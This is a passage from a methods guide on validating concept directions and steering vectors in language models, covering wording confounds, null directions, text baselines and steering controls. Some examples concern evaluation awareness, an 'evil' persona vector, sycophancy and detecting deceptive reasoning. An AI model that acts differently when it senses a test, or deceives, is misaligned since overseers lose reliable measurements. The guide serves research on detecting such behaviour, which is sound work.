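where R₁ and R₂ are the corrected agreements of the two directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to compare a direction for the cost of missed cases with one for the cost of false alarms. It judges their cosine against the split-half agreement within each contrast instead of against 1.

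Said and colleagues compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from machine translations of English messages. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, split-half agreement was 0.76 for native text and 0.63 for translations. With this much noise, identical true directions would give a cosine of about 0.82. The observed cosine was 0.58, which suggests a true cosine of about 0.7, so translated text seems to give a somewhat different direction. For Yoruba in the smallest model, the observed cosine was only 0.30, but identical true directions would give about 0.26, so this comparison provides no evidence of a difference.

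The formula fails when the two data sets share their noise. When the researchers translated native messages into English and back, all fifteen cosines with the original direction exceeded the level the formula predicts for identical directions. The translated messages kept the topics and quirks of the originals.

### Changing only the wording

Split-half agreement can't detect anything that all texts in a class share, such as the instruction used to generate them. A held-out contrast tests for this by expressing the same concept with a different wording, format or source.

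Noël checked whether different wordings give the same direction for evaluation awareness. He wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. One of the test introductions describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and the ordinary ones include a private chat and a request from an application. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary one gave 36 wordings of the contrast. He placed the same tasks after every introduction, so only the introductions differed between the classes. He then built a direction from each wording in ten models.

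With the wording fixed, directions from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. Using only the last token instead of averaging over the prompt gave cosines of 0.98 and 0.35, so the length of the introductions doesn't explain the difference.

The figure of 0.9995 is so high because both classes contain the same tasks, whose contributions almost cancel. Even the direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. The choice of tasks therefore hardly matters, but this is no evidence that the direction represents evaluation awareness in general.

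Noël also found that about 27% of the variance of the directions was common to all the wordings, 40% was specific to the test introduction and 32% to the ordinary one. Two wordings with neither introduction in common would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. The average of 0.37 is higher because it includes pairs that share one introduction.

### How the wording changed a conclusion about model size

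The wording also determined whether larger models appeared more aware of being evaluated. Noël scored each direction on 400 separate prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three wordings, all of which use the test introduction about human supervisors.

| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
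|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The 36 wordings gave 21 positive and 15 negative correlations, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. A correlation over only four models can easily be extreme by chance, so Noël checked whether each wording gave the same trend on new test prompts. The slopes from two halves of the prompts correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after the Spearman–Brown correction. The trend is therefore mostly a stable result of the wording. Correlations of both signs also appeared across six Qwen3 models and across four OLMo-2 models, though most were positive (67% of wordings for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

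Two published studies found trends with opposite signs, and both results lie within the range Noël obtained on Qwen2.5. One of the studies left the Qwen family out of its main analysis because the small models scored unusually high, and cited reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Noël found that the small models scored higher than the large ones under 18 of his 36 wordings. Contamination should raise the scores under any wording, so the unusual scores alone are weak evidence for it.

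### Why more items didn't help

To find out what a more reliable comparison of models would require, Noël used generalizability theory, which divides the variance of a measurement among its sources. Suppose a study averages each model's score over k wordings and n blocks of test items. The reliability of the differences between models is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw measures how much the differences between models change with the wording, σ²_mi measures how much they change with the items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means the comparison would come out the same with other wordings and items.

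On the four Qwen2.5 models, σ²_mw was 13.4 times σ²_mi, and differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one wording and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because σ²_mw/k stays the same, while adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The smallest model had the highest score under 11 wordings and the largest model did under 14, so the ranking depended largely on the choice of wording.

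Even 0.541 is below the conventional target of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach the target if the true differences between models were as large as the published ones. Ten would be enough for the OLMo-2 models, based on the differences he measured there.

These numbers depend on the models and wordings he chose. The share of variance between models was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, but an estimate from four models is very imprecise. He also designed the wordings to be varied, so they are not a random sample of what researchers would write. A narrower set would probably give more similar results. In all three families, however, the wording changed the differences between models more than the items did.

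### Transfer between descriptions, dialogues and stories

A held-out contrast can also change the format of the texts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built vectors for an "evil" persona in the base model OLMo-3-7B, which has no chat training. They had the model continue texts in three formats: descriptions of what a character would do in some situation, dialogues, and stories. They then steered with each vector in all three formats, using new prompts, and a judge model rated how evil the continuations were from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average ratings were below 2. Steering raised them by:

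| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three combined | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

Every vector had a positive effect in every format, although the effect of the dialogue vector on stories was not statistically significant. The test format mattered more than the format used to build the vector. Dialogues were the easiest to steer, even with vectors built from other formats. The description vector had three times as large an effect on dialogues as on stories, a difference that a test on dialogues alone would have missed.

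In a second model, Apertus-8B, the vector built from the same format as the test had the largest effect in all three test formats. The dialogue vector scored 18.6 on dialogues but 5.3 on stories. In OLMo-3, the story vector scored higher on dialogues than the dialogue vector did, but the order reversed when a different judge model filtered the texts and rated the results.

The three vectors had similar effects even though their directions were quite different, with all cosines between them below 0.5. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't give the split-half agreement within each format, so it is unclear how much of the difference in direction is noise. The dialogue vector is probably the noisiest, because only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the judge's filter, compared with 72% of the description pairs.

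### Steering under other prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested transfer on 40 data sets in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model. They built vectors under one prompt and applied them under others, including prompts that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Their measure of transfer, relative steerability, is

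(effect of the transferred vector) / (effect of a vector built under the new prompt)

where each effect is the slope of the model's preference for the target answer as the steering coefficient rises. If the transferred vector has a slope of 0.6 and the new one a slope of 0.8, relative steerability is 0.75. The ratio is unreliable when the denominator is near zero, so a researcher should report both slopes.

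Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under new ones too, but the average effect was smaller, particularly in Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This dependence is a practical problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

The vector that works best for one format may also transfer poorly to others. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares function vectors and concept vectors, which both represent a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Function vectors had the larger effect when they came from prompts in the same format as the test. When they came from French or multiple-choice prompts, their effect on the English test often fell, while concept vectors more often kept a positive effect.

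### Building from several wordings

Combining wordings reduces the part of the direction specific to each one. Suppose each wording of the formality contrast gives δ plus its own extra vector of length 4, and the extra vectors are perpendicular to δ and to one another. With enough messages to make noise negligible, directions from two wordings have a cosine of 9/25 = 0.36, close to Noël's average. Averaging the directions from k wordings leaves δ unchanged and reduces the squared length of the extra part from 16 to 16/k. The gap between the classes in a new wording is then 9/√(9 + 16/k) standard deviations.

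| Wordings averaged | Cosine with δ | Gap in a new wording | AUROC in a new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.98 |

In its own wording, a direction from a single wording would have a gap of 5 and an AUROC of nearly 1.00, so a test in the same wording would hide the problem. A researcher can test for it as follows:

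1. Write at least three wordings that differ in more than a few synonyms. For formality, they could be pairs of requests, pairs of apologies, and messages that people wrote to their managers and to their friends.
2. Build a direction from each wording and measure its split-half agreement.
3. Compute the cosine between every two directions and compare it with √(R₁R₂), the value to expect if only noise separates them.
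4. Leave out one wording, average the directions from the others, and score the result on the one left out. Choose the layer and strength without using the left-out wording. Repeat this until every wording has been left out once.
5. Report the full table, with a row for each building wording, a column for each test wording, and a row for the leave-one-out results.

Each wording should have equal weight in the average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues pooled the filtered texts for their combined vector, which gives more weight to formats with more pairs left after filtering. If each format had started with the same number of pairs, descriptions would have supplied 63% of the pooled pairs and dialogues 12%.

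In the full table, a column of low scores means that the concept is hard to detect or steer in that test wording, whichever wording the direction came from. A row of low scores suggests a poor direction. If the diagonal is high and everything else is low, each direction mostly represents the wording it was built from. A single average over the table would hide these differences.

### When wordings disagree

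Collecting more texts per wording will reduce the disagreement that comes from noise. If the cosine stays well below √(R₁R₂), the true class differences aren't the same for the two wordings. One wording may contain a confound, which a table of its topics, lengths and answer labels could reveal. Otherwise, the wordings may express related but different concepts that share a name.

Two vectors can have similar steering effects and still point in different directions. In the example above, the raw vectors from two wordings have a cosine of only 0.36, but both have a component of length 3 along δ, so both push the model equally far towards formality. This may be why Braun and colleagues got similar average effects from seven prompt styles whose vectors had cosines as low as 0.07. For many pairs of styles, the effects on the 36 data sets had a correlation above 0.8, but the correlations on individual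 prompts varied much more, and some were negative. Vectors with similar average effects can therefore change the answers to different prompts.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds vectors intended to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, using several data sets and types of cue. In Gemma-3 12B, one data set's vector worked on other data sets although it did not align with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different data sets aligned moderately but had no effect on the model's behaviour. Cosine similarities and steering results therefore can't substitute for each other.

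Reading the steered outputs can help identify separate concepts. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues classified the evil continuations from OLMo-3, harm as a means to an end was the most common type for every vector. But the description vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride, and the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. In Apertus-8B, however, the dialogue vector produced more sadism, so the link between format and type of evil doesn't carry over from one model to another. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may resist steering because the model represents each one as several separate behaviours.

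Comparing more wordings can help distinguish a bad estimate from a mixture of concepts. If one direction has low cosines with nine others that are similar to each other, its wording probably has a confound. If the ten directions form two groups, with high cosines within each group and low ones between them, the label probably covers two concepts. For formality, one group might come from polite requests and the other from legal and technical prose. A researcher can average the two groups to get a general detector. To make a chatbot more polite, they should build the direction from the requests and call it politeness.

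## Comparing a score with null directions and surface features

A direction unrelated to a concept can reach a high AUROC on new texts. Unrelated directions average 0.5, because the scores of a direction and its reverse add up to 1. But if the test classes differ in many ways, a single unrelated direction can easily score 0.9 or 0.1. To check whether a score is unusual, a researcher can compare it with the scores of null directions, which carry no information about the concept, and of classifiers that use only simple features of the text.

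### Why an unrelated direction can separate the classes

Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the two test classes, including differences unrelated to the concept. For a random unit vector u in p dimensions, (Δ·u)² averages ‖Δ‖²/p, and the variance of the scores within a class averages tr(Σ)/p. The number of dimensions cancels, so the typical gap between the classes along a random direction is about

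√(‖Δ‖² / tr(Σ))

standard deviations. In the running example this is √(9/100) = 0.3, and 95% of random directions have an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66. Now suppose every formal test message is about work and every casual one is about the weekend. With topic means 10 apart, the gap becomes √(109/100) = 1.04, and the 95% band runs from 0.07 to 0.93. An AUROC of 0.90 on this test set would be unremarkable.

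Noël derived this formula and checked it on his evaluation-awareness prompts. It predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and he observed 0.599. These averages must ignore the sign of the direction, or they would be 0.5. The formula did not explain the differences between models, so it is only a rough guide.

The band is sometimes narrow. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 100 benchmark prompts with 100 prompts from real conversations, and random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. A researcher therefore has to measure the band for each test set.

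### Drawing null directions

| Null direction | How to draw it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw an independent Gaussian number for every dimension | Would any direction separate the test classes? |
| Random with matched covariance | Multiply a random Gaussian vector by Σ^½ | Would any direction along which activations vary a lot separate them? |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the building labels at random and recompute d | Did the real labels matter? |
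| Sign flips | Swap the labels within each contrast pair with probability ½ and recompute d | Did the real labels matter, given the pairs? |

The noise in a difference-in-means direction has the same covariance as the activations, so it tends to be larger in dimensions where the activations vary a lot. Plain random directions lack this bias, so they are a weaker test when the classes also differ along those dimensions.

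Shuffled-label directions follow the covariance of the two classes pooled, which includes the gap between the real classes. In the running example, the pooled activations have a variance of 3.25 along δ and 1 in every other dimension. The cosine between a shuffled-label direction and δ averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a random direction. This widens the 95% band of AUROCs to 0.24–0.76.

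If the original direction came from contrast pairs, the null should keep the pairs together. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show that sign-flipped directions can remain close to the original. The standard deviation of their cosine with it is about

A = rms(Dᵢ·d̂) / rms(‖Dᵢ‖)

where Dᵢ is the difference within pair i and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels, so more data doesn't reduce the overlap. If pair members share 80% of their variance, as in the earlier examples, A is 3.07/7 = 0.44, and 95% of sign-flipped directions score between 0.07 and 0.93. The real direction from 50 pairs scores 0.98 and still beats almost all of them. The raw norms separate the two more clearly, at about 1.0 for the sign-flipped directions and 3.1 for the real one.

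These nulls remove confounds along with the concept. A researcher can keep a known confound by shuffling the labels within each of the confound's groups. In the data set with a 70/30 topic mix, shuffling within topics leaves the mix unchanged, so the null directions point mostly along the topic difference. They score about 0.70 on new messages with the same mix, compared with 0.87 for the direction built from the real labels. A researcher who compared 0.87 with 0.5 instead would attribute to the concept some separation that comes from the topic.

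*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle. Its classifiers predict whether inserting an activation from a chain of reasoning will help the model succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so the paper shuffles within positions. The real classifiers' AUROC was higher than with the shuffle by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which shows that they detect more than position.

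### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) made a comparison of this kind in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained classifiers to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a classifier could do well only by memorising each word's label.

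A linear classifier reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 26.0 points, selectivity. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its high accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. For instance, the task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb.

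A difference in means has little capacity to memorise, so memorisation is unlikely to explain a high score, particularly when the test data come from another source. But Noël points out that the way a researcher constructs the direction can still produce a high score. He therefore repeats the whole construction as a control, changing only the labels.

### Selecting and scoring the nulls

Each null must go through the same layer selection and scoring as the real direction:

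1. Shuffle the building labels once and use that shuffle to build a direction at every candidate layer and token position.
2. Choose the layer and position with the rule used for the real direction.
3. Score the chosen direction on the test set. If the real score ignores the sign of the direction, ignore it here too.
4. Repeat this K times. If b of the nulls score at least as high as the real direction, the p-value is (1 + b)/(K + 1).

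This procedure also shows how much selecting the best layer can raise a score by itself. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), classifiers trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers. At their best layers, they averaged 0.56, with a maximum of 0.62. The real classifiers scored 0.71 to 0.77, which is still higher, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.488 suggests.

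Shuffling the labels once for all layers preserves the similarity between directions at neighbouring layers. Noël also tried random directions with the same correlation between adjacent layers as the real ones, 0.89. The correlation between random directions fell faster with distance between layers, so taking the best layer gave them more nearly independent chances of a high score. The real directions scored below the random-direction null in six of seven models, but below the shuffled-label null in only three.

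The number of null directions limits how small the p-value can be. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports a best AUROC of 0.81, at layer 63, and compares it with ten random directions at that layer, which scored 0.48 ± 0.10. Ten nulls can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. The comparison also favours the reported score, because it was the highest across layers, while the random directions were scored only at layer 63.

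### An AUROC of 0.98 inside a wide band

Yen applied a classifier to claims from biographies with an altered year. At layer 28, it separated the 108 claims that restored the original year from the 62 that copied the altered one with an AUROC of 0.98. The two groups were matched, since both came from the same texts and instruction.

However, 95% of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. By the formula above, a band this wide means that the two groups' averages were about as far apart as a typical claim was from its own group's average. The bands were 0.6 to 0.9 wide at every layer, so many of the classifier's scores at other layers were unremarkable. At layer 19, for example, the classifier scored 0.91, but random directions reached 0.92.

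Yen then corrected for testing 21 layers with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Only layer 28 remained significant, and only with some nulls:

| Null at layer 28, matched contrast | Draws | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal in all dimensions | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Random, covariance of the training activations | 2,000 | 0.01 |
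| Random, covariance of the claim activations | 2,000 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled training labels | 100 | Cannot be below 0.21 |

The last row is uninformative because 100 draws can't give an uncorrected p-value below 1/101. The third null is hard to beat because it tends to draw directions along which the claims vary, and that variation includes the difference between the two groups. Failing to beat it doesn't show that the classifier missed the conflict, but the strength of the evidence depends on which null a reader finds most relevant.

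These results are consistent with the p-value of 0.0005 from Yen's permutation test. That test shuffled the labels of the test set, while the null directions show whether an arbitrary direction would do as well on the correct labels.

### Published scores and sign-flipped directions

Noël applied sign flips to directions that Manek released with his study of evaluation awareness. Manek built them from 204 questions, each with two versions that differed in the answer letter. For each null direction, Noël randomly flipped the signs of some of the 204 differences between versions and averaged them all. He then scored the result by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, as in the published scores.

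He tested four Qwen2.5 models with two prompt formats, since Manek's released code contained both. Measured as the AUROC's distance from 0.5, the average score of the null directions was 70% to 116% of the published score, and it was higher than the published score in two of the eight cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published distance was 0.190 (an AUROC of 0.69), and the null averages for the two formats were 0.220 and 0.203.

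The format also changed which models passed. The smallest model had a published distance of 0.211. Its null average was 0.148 in one format, about two standard deviations lower, but 0.206 in the other. When the published distance had to exceed the null average by two standard deviations, one model passed in the first format and two others passed in the second.

The results show that a distance of 0.2 from chance is weak evidence on this test set, but Noël does not conclude that the models lack a representation of evaluation. Luo and colleagues found that sign-flipped directions can overlap with the original, and overlap in either direction counts towards a score that ignores the sign. Some of the high null scores may therefore come from directions close to the published ones.

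### Classifiers that see only the text

A surface-feature check trains a classifier on simple properties of the test texts, such as their length or the counts of individual words, and scores it on held-out texts. In Noël's test data, a classifier using word counts separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595, and word counts with shuffled labels gave 0.515. One class was synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other was real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "would" indicated the first class, and "write" and "message" indicated the second.

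Any direction related to the format or source of these texts can therefore separate them, so a high score is weak evidence for evaluation awareness. But the check doesn't prove that a direction responds only to words. If every formal test message ends with "Regards", that word alone gives an AUROC of 1, while a direction that represents formality and is unaffected by the word might score 0.98. The word classifier's score of 0.993 also can't be compared fairly with the direction's score, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of the test data and the direction was not.

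Some concepts are partly a matter of word choice. For example, "u" and "hey" are part of what makes text informal, so a classifier can reasonably rely on them to detect informality.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a classifier as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text baseline. This margin can be small. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), classifiers on weighted word counts scored 0.84 to 0.97, and classifiers on activations scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher in Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher in Gemma. However, a text baseline of 0.97 leaves little room for a larger margin.

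The text baseline also needs enough data. For toxicity, the word-count classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The same activation classifier could therefore beat the baseline trained on 500 labels and lose to the one trained on about 5,000.

Texts with misleading wording are a better test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicts which capabilities a query requires, on three scales. On 220 queries whose wording suggested the wrong answer, classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's activations got all three scales right 60% of the time. Three text-only baselines scored 36% to 39%. For formality, a researcher could test polite messages that quote slang and casual messages that mention a formal letter.

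If writing such texts isn't practical, the researcher can check whether the projections rise with the word classifier's score within each class. The stronger this relationship is, the more likely it is that the direction depends on the same words rather than on something else.

If a surface feature of the text predicts the label poorly, that feature can't explain a classifier's high score. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.54, so length can't account for their classifiers' scores of 0.80 to 0.97. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studies how to predict when a model's reasoning commits to deception, and reports that word-count baselines scored near chance while activations carried a useful signal.

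Another check is to run the texts through a model with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses such models to separate structure already in the input from structure that a trained model computes. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the trained version's advantage in predicting place coordinates grew with depth, reaching about 25 standard deviations by the final layers. If a concept direction scores equally well in random and trained models, training explains none of the separation.

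### Controls for steering

A steering vector can change the output because it represents the concept or because it disrupts the model. Steering with random directions of the same length tests for disruption. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B with a correctness direction, using coefficients from −5 to 5. The error rate fell from 61% at −5 to 52% at +5, a change of 9.1 points. Random directions of equal length changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the correctness direction changed it by 0.3 points.

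The specificity test of Wu and colleagues, outlined earlier, also uses a control concept. With Paris as the target and Tokyo as the control, it measures the change in

log p(target words) − log p(control words)

on neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is". A vector that makes all city names equally more likely leaves the difference unchanged and fails. The test used only five random directions, though, so an unrelated sixth would have a one-in-six chance of beating them all.

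The test can't distinguish the concept of Paris from the word "Paris", because many of the building sentences contained the name. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the names out. If a direction built only from descriptions such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" still favoured words about Paris, that would be stronger evidence that it represents the concept.

Another control is to subtract the vector as well as add it. If the direction represents the concept, subtracting a moderate amount should have roughly the opposite effect of adding it. A vector that only disrupts the model usually shifts the output the same way in both cases. A sycophancy vector for Llama 2 failed this check on multiple-choice questions, where adding it and subtracting it both lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer.

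Luo and colleagues combined several of these controls on a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They matched the vectors by their effect on neutral prompts instead of by length. Adding the real vector moved the preference for the target answer by +4.23, and subtracting it moved the preference by −3.90. They compared the first effect with 320 directions of each kind:

| Null direction | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above the real effect | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
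|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Sign flips | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The vector passed the first two comparisons at the 0.01 threshold but narrowly failed the third, with a corrected p-value of 0.016. All four sign-flipped vectors that scored higher than it had cosines of at least 0.80 with it, so they pointed in much the same direction. The failure is therefore poor evidence that an unrelated direction would work as well. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines alongside the p-value.

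They also ran the tests on a vector for switching from English to French, which passed every comparison in both models they tried. This positive control shows that a vector can pass the tests, which makes a failure easier to interpret.

Random directions can also damage a model's responses. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, random vectors about as large as the strongest feature interventions reduced the variety of words in Qwen's responses to 65% of normal. They therefore compared types of damage as well as amounts. Subtracting three particular features had filled some responses with placeholders, so they also subtracted five other sets of three features, matched for length and for the angles between them. None of the 360 responses contained placeholders, although many were damaged in other ways. Other meaningful directions can therefore be a stricter control than random ones.

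### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC on building texts but about 0.5 on new ones | No difference between the classes, or too few examples | Add examples and see whether split-half agreement rises |
| AUROC well below 0.5 on new texts | Contrast pairs split between the sets, or a confound that runs the other way in the new texts | Keep pairs together, then compare the composition of the two sets |
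| High AUROC, but random directions match it | Test classes that differ in many ways | Test on texts matched for everything except the concept |
| AUROC above ordinary shuffles but not above shuffles within topics | A difference in topic | Rebuild and test with the topics balanced |
| Word counts separate the classes equally well | A direction that follows surface wording, or a test set that is easy for any method | Test on texts with misleading wording |
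| Only one layer beats the nulls | Luck in choosing the layer, or normalisation at the final layer | Retest that layer on new data, using activations from before the normalisation |
| Directions agree across samples but not across wordings | A confound in one wording, or several concepts under one name | Compare the cosines among many wordings |
| Cosine with the length direction near 1 | Special tokens in the mean, or classes of different lengths | Remove the special tokens first, then match the lengths |
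| Random vectors steer as well as the real one | General disruption, or a direction unrelated to the concept | Repeat at lower strengths |
| Adding and subtracting the vector have the same effect | Excessive strength, or a direction unrelated to the output measured | Increase the coefficient gradually from zero in both directions |
| A related concept's vector steers equally well | A component that both concepts share | Measure target words against control words |
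| High AUROC but no steering effect | Wrong layer, too little strength, or a direction the model doesn't use | Try other layers and relative strengths on the selection set |
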